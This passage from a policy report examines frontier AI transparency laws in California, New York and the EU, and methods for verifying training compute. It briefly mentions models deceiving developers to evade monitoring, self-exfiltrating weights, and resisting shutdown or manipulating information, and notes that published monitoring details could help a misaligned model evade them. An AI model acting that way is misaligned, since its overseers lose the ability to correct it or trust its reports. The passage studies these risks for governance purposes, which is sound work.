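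A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version without delay. The company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed or are about to be replaced. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of the model's architecture and of the tests.

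The American states receive much less in confidence. The main document they receive regularly is the quarterly summary of internal-use risk assessments described earlier. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York the AI office must agree to it. Both laws require a summary of "any assessment" and leave the assessment's content to the company's framework. New York's office may pass the summaries to other agencies. California's law, in the copy at AGORA, expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' complaints but does not mention forwarding these summaries. Both states exempt the summaries from release under public-records laws.

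New York, like Illinois, also forbids large developers to operate without a registration document. The document lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, but nothing about its models, and the company must renew it every two years. The public may benefit mainly from the list of registered developers that the office must publish, because it will show which companies accept that the law covers them.

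### Incident reports

| | When the clock starts | Deadline for the first report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Developer may amend |
| New York | A finding, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Developer may amend |
| EU Code | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks while unresolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |

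Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An American report can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. A European report describes the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, and eventually gives a root-cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the model's behaviour and any pattern of near misses. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, 2025).

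The short American deadlines matter less than they seem because few events trigger them. Stolen weights or loss of control must be reported only if someone has been hurt. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. But only the developer is likely to see such behaviour, and the developer judges whether the risk has materially increased. New York's original text was broader and, according to the National Law Review, its reportable incidents included theft or escape of weights, critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. Europe's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach covers the theft of weights and a model copying itself out, whether or not anyone is injured.

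The public will see little of what these incident reports contain. California's first annual report, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents, and New York's first is due a year later. If California received only one or two reports, even the combined figures might have to stay vague to protect the company concerned.

### Whether anyone has to state training compute

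The duties cover the five claims set out at the start very unevenly.

| Claim | California | New York | EU, for a signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No duty to state it | None in the statute; the office could consider adding one | In documentation available to the AI Office |
| Kind of training | No | No | Methods documented for the AI Office; summary of training content published |
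| Safety tests | Published summary | Published summary | Full report to the AI Office; summary published where necessary |
| Internal deployment | Confidential summary | Confidential summary | Covered in the framework and in reports on released models |
| Incidents | Narrow definition | Narrow definition | Wider definition, with root causes |

California's and New York's statutes apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither requires a developer to state how many operations it used. A company that files the required documents implies that its model exceeded the threshold. If a company files nothing, an outsider cannot tell from the published record whether its model was below the threshold or the company ignored the law. New York's AI office has the power to consider further reporting requirements and could close this gap by regulation.

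Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers to include the computing resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, in their technical documentation. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, and AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) shows that signatories keep earlier versions for ten years after a model's release. The chapter only encourages them to consider publishing any of it. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, and include evidence that the threshold is met. The European regulator should therefore hold a company-reported compute figure for every model that crosses the threshold. A study published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under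 the EU AI Act*, treats verifying both declared and undeclared training runs as an open problem.

The European rules also have a gap around internal deployment. A company must produce a Model Report when it puts a model on the market, so a model it keeps for its own researchers may never have one. The company's framework must still take account of models it is developing or using, and a later report may describe what the internal model contributed, but by then the internal use could have been going on for months.

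### Penalties and protection for employees

In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it makes a prohibited false statement, fails to make a required filing or breaks its own framework. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The bans on false statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to report incidents also apply to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clauses cover only large ones, so a smaller developer that breaks these rules faces no fine under either statute.

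Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds include breaching the Act's duties and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The American fines could hardly deter a large company by themselves. If the company admitted that it had lied about catastrophic risk, or a court found that it had, the loss of customers and investors would probably cost it more than the fine.

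Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a report is false. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors each quarter.

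SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on a data pipeline might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of the law, which can include a breach of the company's framework. A danger that breaks no rule is harder to report safely. SB 53's protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists.

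New York's original RAISE Act included a ban on retaliation, according to the National Law Review, but the amended Act has none, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. In Europe, the Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The EU's Whistleblower Directive provides firmer protection. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and, under certain conditions, protects people who go public.

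### Compliance so far

Most leading companies had safety frameworks before any statute required them. METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025. That month Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A state can penalise a company for breaking the framework it adopted under the statute, but a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is much harder to enforce.

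Voluntary reporting had been patchy. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that normally describes a model's safety tests, and said the model was not at the frontier. Under SB 53, whether such a model needs a report depends on its training compute, but readers would still not have that figure to check OpenAI's explanation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by academic researchers, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found companies especially secretive about training data and training compute. They changed the questions and the set of companies after 2024, so the drop does not measure a decline in openness alone. SB 53 had not yet taken effect when the 2025 scores came out, so they can serve only as a baseline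 for it. Companies could comply fully with the state laws without answering the index's questions about compute.

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied. Disclosure helped because an outside group could compare the published framework with the model's system card. The dispute also shows that companies have considerable room to interpret their obligations when they write the rules themselves.

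California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence either way, because the law was eleven months old and the incident reports are secret. New York's Act had not yet taken effect. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the European rules became enforceable for new models in 2026 and will become enforceable for existing ones in 2027, so Europe had also had little time to build an enforcement record.

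### What developers could report about internal use

The laws require summaries of internal-use risk but don't define a useful summary. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions for developers to answer. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core computer systems, even if customers can use it too. This avoids a loophole in definitions that cover only unreleased models, since a released model with access to the training system may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

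Their questions fall under capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They ask how long models typically run without human steering, who may use them, and what share of the company's inference (the computing spent on running models) goes to internal ones. Because companies would bear some cost in answering everything, the paper picks out four questions to begin with:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
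- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones;
- what safeguards are in place;
- what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these is the most promising because it requires companies to report a number. If a company reported that people had reviewed 90% of such changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, a regulator would know what to ask about without understanding every detail of the system. The figure would need a common definition, since a one-line correction and a redesign of the training process could each count as one change.

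Publishing these answers carries risks. A rival might learn of a large training run months before release, or see computing power shifting towards internal research and speed up its own. Detailed descriptions of monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Public reporting could also discourage a company from looking for problems it would have to reveal. A developer might also point to a rival's weaker controls as a reason not to improve its own.

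Charnock and colleagues would mostly have companies publish short summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A company could report its compute allocation in normalised form and wait before disclosing how a model relates to others. They want a new report after any significant change, and at least every 90 days, because internal systems keep changing between product releases. For now, they would largely let companies decide what to make public, which is convenient for companies but gives the first say over disclosure to the party with something to hide.

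They also concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check its report, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later embarrass the company. That seems optimistic, since internal systems leave few traces outside the company, the American fines are small, and the commercial advantage of faster research could be very large. The paper's better answer is to give outside evaluators access to the models. It cites an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models.

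### Securities law and Anthropic's draft prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the American public already have to disclose serious risks. The Securities Act of 1933 requires them to file a registration statement, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects the statement to describe the main factors that make the investment risky. Investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood or omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they took reasonable care. This rule is stricter than SB 53's, which excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

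Reuters reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that was not yet public, and an opinion article in Common Dreams relayed Reuters' account. In the draft, Anthropic reportedly warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models could "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information". The draft described overlapping product launches as inherent to staying at the frontier. It also reported at least $518 billion in commitments for computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of which the company could not cancel.

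The computing commitments may be more useful than the warnings for studying AI safety. They suggest what a long pause would cost Anthropic, and no state AI law required the company to publish them. They do not show how much compute any model used, because the same money pays for training, research and serving customers.

The warnings are harder to interpret. A company can be sued for omitting a material risk but seldom suffers for including an unnecessary one, so lawyers tend to list everything, with little indication of how likely each risk is. A risk is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, so the prospectus covers harm to other people only to the extent that it might reduce the value of the shares through lawsuits, regulation or lost business. The Common Dreams article objected that such disclosures "do nothing for the public", which bears the risk without having agreed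 to it. It also pointed out that the SEC can delay an offering but cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

Studies of whether securities disclosure benefits investors have had mixed results. George Stigler (1964) compared new share issues from before and after the SEC's creation and found little improvement in investors' returns. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) made a better comparison, using a 1964 law that extended existing disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. From when the law was proposed until it took effect, the companies most affected outperformed similar listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1%, which suggests that investors valued the new information.

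A study of mining offers more direct evidence about safety. From 2010, American mine owners with shares registered at the SEC had to include their safety violations in financial reports, although the same information was already on a government website. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these owners' mines with those of other owners and found that citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Showing investors the safety records apparently changed managers' behavior. But the citations were written by government inspectors, whereas frontier developers report on their own performance.

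### The Toxics Release Inventory

After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required American factories to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The law did not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in 1989, plant by plant, in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

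James Hamilton (1995) found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, though stricter pollution laws in the same years account for part of this.

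Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from plants that had dropped below the threshold and stopped reporting. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' figures with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the changes the monitors measured. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the companies' reports also did not appear to follow the pattern expected of genuine measurements.

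Residents could use the Inventory to compare two plants because both reported pounds of the same chemical. Frontier reports don't yet allow this kind of comparison, since two AI companies can each call a risk "high" and mean different things by it. The compute threshold also gives developers a reason to behave as Bennear described. A developer near 10^26 operations might stop training early and make up the difference in the ways Ansari describes, and the model would no longer appear in the reports even though it was no safer.

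### Disclosure as a first step

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A specific safety test written into law in 2023 would probably be useless today. A reporting duty can remain useful as the technology changes, and it holds companies to safety commitments. It also costs much less than a licensing system if the risk turns out to be smaller than feared.

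Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more sceptical of disclosure in general. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argued that lawmakers keep choosing it because it is cheap and avoids harder decisions, while the people it is meant to help rarely read or use it. Most of their examples were consumer documents such as loan forms and privacy notices. Readers of frontier AI reports have more expertise, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows that at least some of them read closely. The point about lawmakers is harder to dismiss, because a legislature can pass a transparency law, describe it as a first step and then do nothing more.

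The more serious problem for Bailey's case is that the reports are supposed to supply the evidence for later rules. If companies choose the tests, write the summaries and are the only ones who know about most incidents, a legislature could receive several years of reassuring reports and conclude that nothing more is needed. A falsehood might come to light only after the harm the law was meant to prevent. This is a reason to add checks to disclosure rather than abandon it, and the existing laws contain a few. Illinois requires an annual audit. The European Code asks signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. A company cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

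Those evaluators can repeat a safety test, but they can't learn from testing a released model how much compute went into it or what an unreleased model is doing inside the company. Readings from air monitors could cast doubt on factories' chemical reports because the government ran the monitors independently of the companies. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI would be measuring chips and electricity independently, which could test a developer's compute figure but would reveal little about the quality of its safety work.

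## Measuring compute and checking training runs

A developer's compute figure has to fit the number of chips the company had and the time it spent running them. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak is the computing speed its manufacturer says it can reach under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for training. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and some break down.

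A cluster of 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second (roughly the peak of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed. At 40% utilisation the total is about 1.6 × 10^26, and at 25% it is about 9.7 × 10^25. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore cover the run at 40% but not the one at 25%, although both used the same chips for the same time. The run reaches the threshold at 25.7% utilisation. An outsider might learn the number of chips from purchase orders and the number of days from electricity use, but only the operator knows the utilisation.

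Both percentages are realistic. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) reported utilisation of 46% for Google's PaLM model and 21% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model. Developers often repeat some operations to save memory. PaLM's figure is 46% without these repeats and 58% with them, so anyone writing a rule has to specify which count it uses.

A second method estimates compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who has the inputs for both methods can check one result against the other. Meta published these inputs, but the companies with the most capable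 closed models seldom publish theirs.

Outsiders can still use chip counts to rule out companies that have too few chips to pass the 10^26 threshold. A company with 5,000 such chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, even at 100% utilisation and with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed. If a company has 50,000 chips, outsiders can conclude only that it could have passed the threshold.

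### Six sources of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who holds it | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer logs | Operations, data, methods and abandoned runs | The developer | In daily use inside companies; outsiders need consent or a legal power |
| Cloud records and KYC | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | The cloud company | Billing records exist; duties to check customers' owners are new and narrow |
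| Chip registries and location checks | Who received a chip and roughly where it is | Chipmakers, operators and, for some exports, the US government | Location software in use on part of the fleet; no general registry |
| Data-centre power | That a large cluster is running, and its rough size | Utilities and site operators | Meters in use; nobody has shown that they can reliably identify training |
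| Saved checkpoints | That a claimed series of steps produced a given model | The developer | Research |
| Hardware attestation | That a genuine chip ran particular software | The operator, relying on the chipmaker's keys | Available for chips and servers; research for whole training runs |

Developer logs are the most detailed of these records. They cover minute-by-minute utilisation, the data used to train the model, and the experiments the company abandoned, but the developer can edit them. As a partial remedy, the developer can send an outsider a hash of each day's log, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, but the outsider can later use it to check whether a log is the one the company had that day. This would not expose an entry that was false from the start, or a second run on chips that the company never logged.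 Finding a second run requires accounting for all the company's chips, which is why the records of cloud companies and chipmakers matter.

### Cloud records and the Commerce Department's November rule

A cloud company knows from its billing records which customer rented which chips and for how long, but it usually doesn't know what the customer did with them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting enough computing power for advanced AI. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, had gone some way towards this. Belfield noted that it required American companies to tell the government about their frontier training runs, large data centres and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. He wanted the largest data centres to send auditors anonymised usage reports, which inspectors would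 later check against the machines on site.

Cloud records are least useful when developers own their data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do, because no outside company bills them for computing. When there is an outside provider, it may not be neutral. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would be reporting on a large customer in which it holds a stake.

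The United States now has a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for computing power, but its purpose is to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. Those companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, though they appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule on remote computing, which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

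That unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than any frontier developer. It also avoids the problem of utilisation because it measures the capacity on offer, which a data centre can state in advance.

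Under the rule, the exporter has to find out what the data centre knows about its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter is presumed to know that the sale needs a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Capacity at separate sites is counted together if the sites are networked to work as one. The rule also covers a customer from another country that is training a model for a Chinese company. Data centres that already sold such access had 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

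Some of this may not survive a challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. Commerce now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such arrangements, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. In May 2025 the department had described training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use, which is much weaker than a ban, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Companies that relied on the narrower reading of the rules now have to decide whether to report themselves.

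The rule shows that officials can write a workable KYC duty for computing power, with a numerical trigger, a way to add up linked sites and a consequence for failing to provide information. It doesn't give a government information about how much compute an American developer used at home, but Congress could apply the same design to domestic customers with a much higher trigger.

### What customer checks have cost and found in banking

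Banks have worked under similar duties for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require American banks to identify their customers, report cash transactions above $10,000, and file a suspicious-activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. Banks may not tell the customer about the suspicious-activity report.

Small banks bear proportionately more of the cost. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined eleven banks in 2020 and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Large banks still spend far more in total. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them, reported that the 19 institutions it surveyed in 2018 spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people on this work.

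The same survey found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of suspicious-activity reports. The institute wanted lighter rules, and its figure understates the reports' value because investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank. More than 72% of staff surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies told the Accountability Office that they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Still, Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that the anti-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, though any such estimate depends on a guess about how much criminal money there is.

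Part of the trouble is that American financial institutions file so many suspicious-activity reports, about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Előd Takáts (2011) explained why they might file too many. If the government fines a bank for missing a suspicious transaction but not for reporting an innocent one, the bank reports anything doubtful, and the useful reports get lost. A compute scheme could avoid this because so few customers rent chips by the tens of thousands that an official could read every report and telephone every customer.

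Cloud companies would find it harder than banks to decide what is suspicious. Bank staff can learn from decades of criminal cases, but there is no comparable record of dangerous training runs, and a bill for 20,000 chips looks much the same whatever the customer trained on them. Requiring cloud companies to report every job above a fixed size would be more reliable than relying on their judgement, but it would give customers a reason to split their jobs. American law makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. A compute law would need an equivalent, because the Commerce Department's rule counts linked data centres together but not unconnected ones.

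Banks have also neglected these checks when they interfered with business. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transaction volume outside automatic monitoring for six years. Ansari also concludes from banking that checks by intermediaries withstand cross-border evasion only when international bodies support them. Anti-money-laundering rules have such bodies and cover more than 200 jurisdictions, but computing power has nothing similar, so a developer refused by a provider in one country could try a provider in another.

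### Locating the chips

A chip registry would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each owner. Belfield proposed one, followed by random audits to check that the chips were in their registered locations. No general registry exists, but the November rule creates a small part of one. American companies that use its exemption for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries must report each month what they shipped, how many, to whom and when.

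Location checks test whether a chip has stayed where it should be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If someone moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds. The smuggler could delay the replies but not speed them up. The method is too imprecise to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

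Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install on their own servers, estimates where chips are located. It also records power use and how busy each chip is, as Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Power use and chip activity are among the things an auditor of a training run would most like to know. But Nvidia cannot use the software to switch a chip off, and at first any operator could decline to install it. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status. Tom's Hardware also reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data.

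On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require the software at all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised physical inspections after delivery. The software then covered more than 100,000 chips, enough for two clusters the size of the one in the example above. Nvidia disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) found no start date either.

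Congress was close to giving location checks legal force. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to pass on credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By 4 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but neither chamber had yet passed the final text. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now requires chip tracking of its own customers, which weakens that objection.

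The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, shows why someone other than the seller should count the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his dealings with the company and said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's count may be accurate, but Nvidia was vouching for one of its large customers.

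A larger gap for frontier AI is that the bill covers chips sent abroad and Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States, while the leading American developers do much of their training at home. Even a perfect location record would not show who was using a chip or for what. Commerce would also need staff to follow up discrepancies, and Transformer describes the department's enforcement arm as extremely short of resources.

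### Reading the electricity meter

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so 50,000 of them need about 70 megawatts. That is close to the 68.4 megawatts that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia reclaimed in April. Utilities already meter sites of this size, and operators cannot easily alter the utility's records.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Inspectors could check one figure against the other. If a site declared 20,000 H100s but drew 70 megawatts, far more than those chips should need, they would have good reason to visit. But newer chips do more work per watt, so power use alone gives only a rough idea of computing capacity.

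Power readings may also help indicate whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Meta's engineers reported that this could make a data centre's power draw jump by tens of megawatts during the training of Llama 3. Serving customers usually produces a smoother load. But the swings strain the grid, so operators have their own reasons to even them out with batteries or filler calculations, which would also hide the pattern.

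### Replaying a training run

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. An auditor could use two consecutive checkpoints to check the developer's account of the training. The auditor would obtain the data and random settings used between them, repeat the training steps from the first checkpoint, and see whether they produce the second.

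An auditor could check a run by replaying a random sample of its segments. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. An auditor who replays 30 at random has about a 96% chance of hitting at least one false segment. If the developer falsified only ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Replaying 30 segments would take 3% of the original compute, which for the 90-day example means using the entire cluster for 2.7 days. Auditors don't own such clusters, so they would have to borrow the developer's or rent another and copy the developer's most valuable files onto it.

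The technique is not yet secure. Two chips doing the same calculation can round numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches. Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed one such scheme, proof of learning. Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023) then showed how to forge records that would pass the check. In September 2026, Ansari still classed proof of training as research. A successful replay would also not show whether the developer had trained other models on other machines.

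### Evidence from the chip itself

Hardware attestation would provide evidence from the chip itself. The chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, using a secret key that the chipmaker put inside it during manufacture. Anyone with the chipmaker's public certificate can check the signature. According to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence does this on Nvidia's two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, to confirm that components are genuine and correctly configured. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it collects only operating data.

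A stronger version runs the work inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot look into or change. A developer could then prove that it ran a particular program without revealing the data. Ansari found that the hardware was already on the market, but that none of the four major AI and cloud providers he studied offered it to customers using their models. He expects that offering it will take two or three years of engineering. He rates hardware-signed certificates for individual results as still needing five to ten years of research. His companion study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), also covers twenty mechanisms and gives some of them two readiness ratings, because a simple version may be available years before a secure one.

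Belfield described a cruder test, which Yonadav Shavit had proposed in 2023. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's secrets stay safe. The test works only if the auditor has a complete list of chips, which again requires a registry.

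All these methods depend on trusting whoever made the key. If Nvidia certifies its own chips, a foreign government or a suspicious regulator will want another party to examine the design. Someone also has to decide which software is acceptable, because an accurate attestation that a chip ran a program doesn't show whether the program was safe.

### Quantity and practice

Compute records are much better at showing how much training took place than what kind. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers in power or cloud records. A company could move a large share of its chips from serving the public to training a model on cyberattacks, and these records might barely change. To detect the shift, someone would need to see the training tasks and how the company scored the model's answers. A training-compute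 threshold also misses any capability that a developer adds after training.

Outside records still make lying harder. A developer hiding a large training run has to keep its account consistent with its chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts, and others hold copies of all three. It can understate how much it used its chips far more safely than it can deny having them. A regulator would therefore gain more by requiring developers to keep utilisation records, and spot-checking them, than by counting chips more precisely.

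### Which institutions can use these tools

The same tool can be more useful in one institutional setting than in another. Ansari considered twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use, such as metering each request, checking customers' identities and cutting off access. He judged whether each would be central, supporting, irrelevant or impossible in four such settings.

| Setting | Central | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
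|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation within one country | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreements between countries | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Rules set by cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation was the weakest approach. Its one central tool is reading a model's written reasoning, which companies can agree to expose without a law. Three tools are blocked under self-regulation: trusted execution environments, mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer, and hardware-signed certificates for each answer. All three need an independent body to certify them, and Ansari argues that companies that set their own standards cannot supply one. Cloud platforms were the strongest because all the traffic passes through their systems and they can refuse it.

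The ratings deserve some caution. Ansari made them himself. A second person re-rated the technological readiness of seven of the twenty tools and agreed on five, but nobody else checked the ratings for the four settings, so the table is one researcher's informed opinion. It also covers models in use, although several of the tools have close counterparts for training. It gives a favourable picture of the threats, since none of the twenty tools was adequate against a state-level operator determined to evade it.

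The three blocked tools also matter less for now than they appear to in the table. Two of them still need research, and Ansari rates those two irrelevant to domestic regulation and cloud platforms as well. Relying on self-regulation would therefore mean giving up one near-term tool, the trusted execution environment.

Ansari defined self-regulation to exclude any industry group that has accredited laboratories, independent auditors or a shared certifying authority, and he accepts that such a group could earn higher ratings. Competitors can set up a body to examine them, as the New York Clearing House shows. The White House accord includes a promise of external auditors. Whether it avoids Ansari's low rating depends on who accredits those auditors and whether the companies can overrule that choice.

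## Independent audits and licensed verifiers

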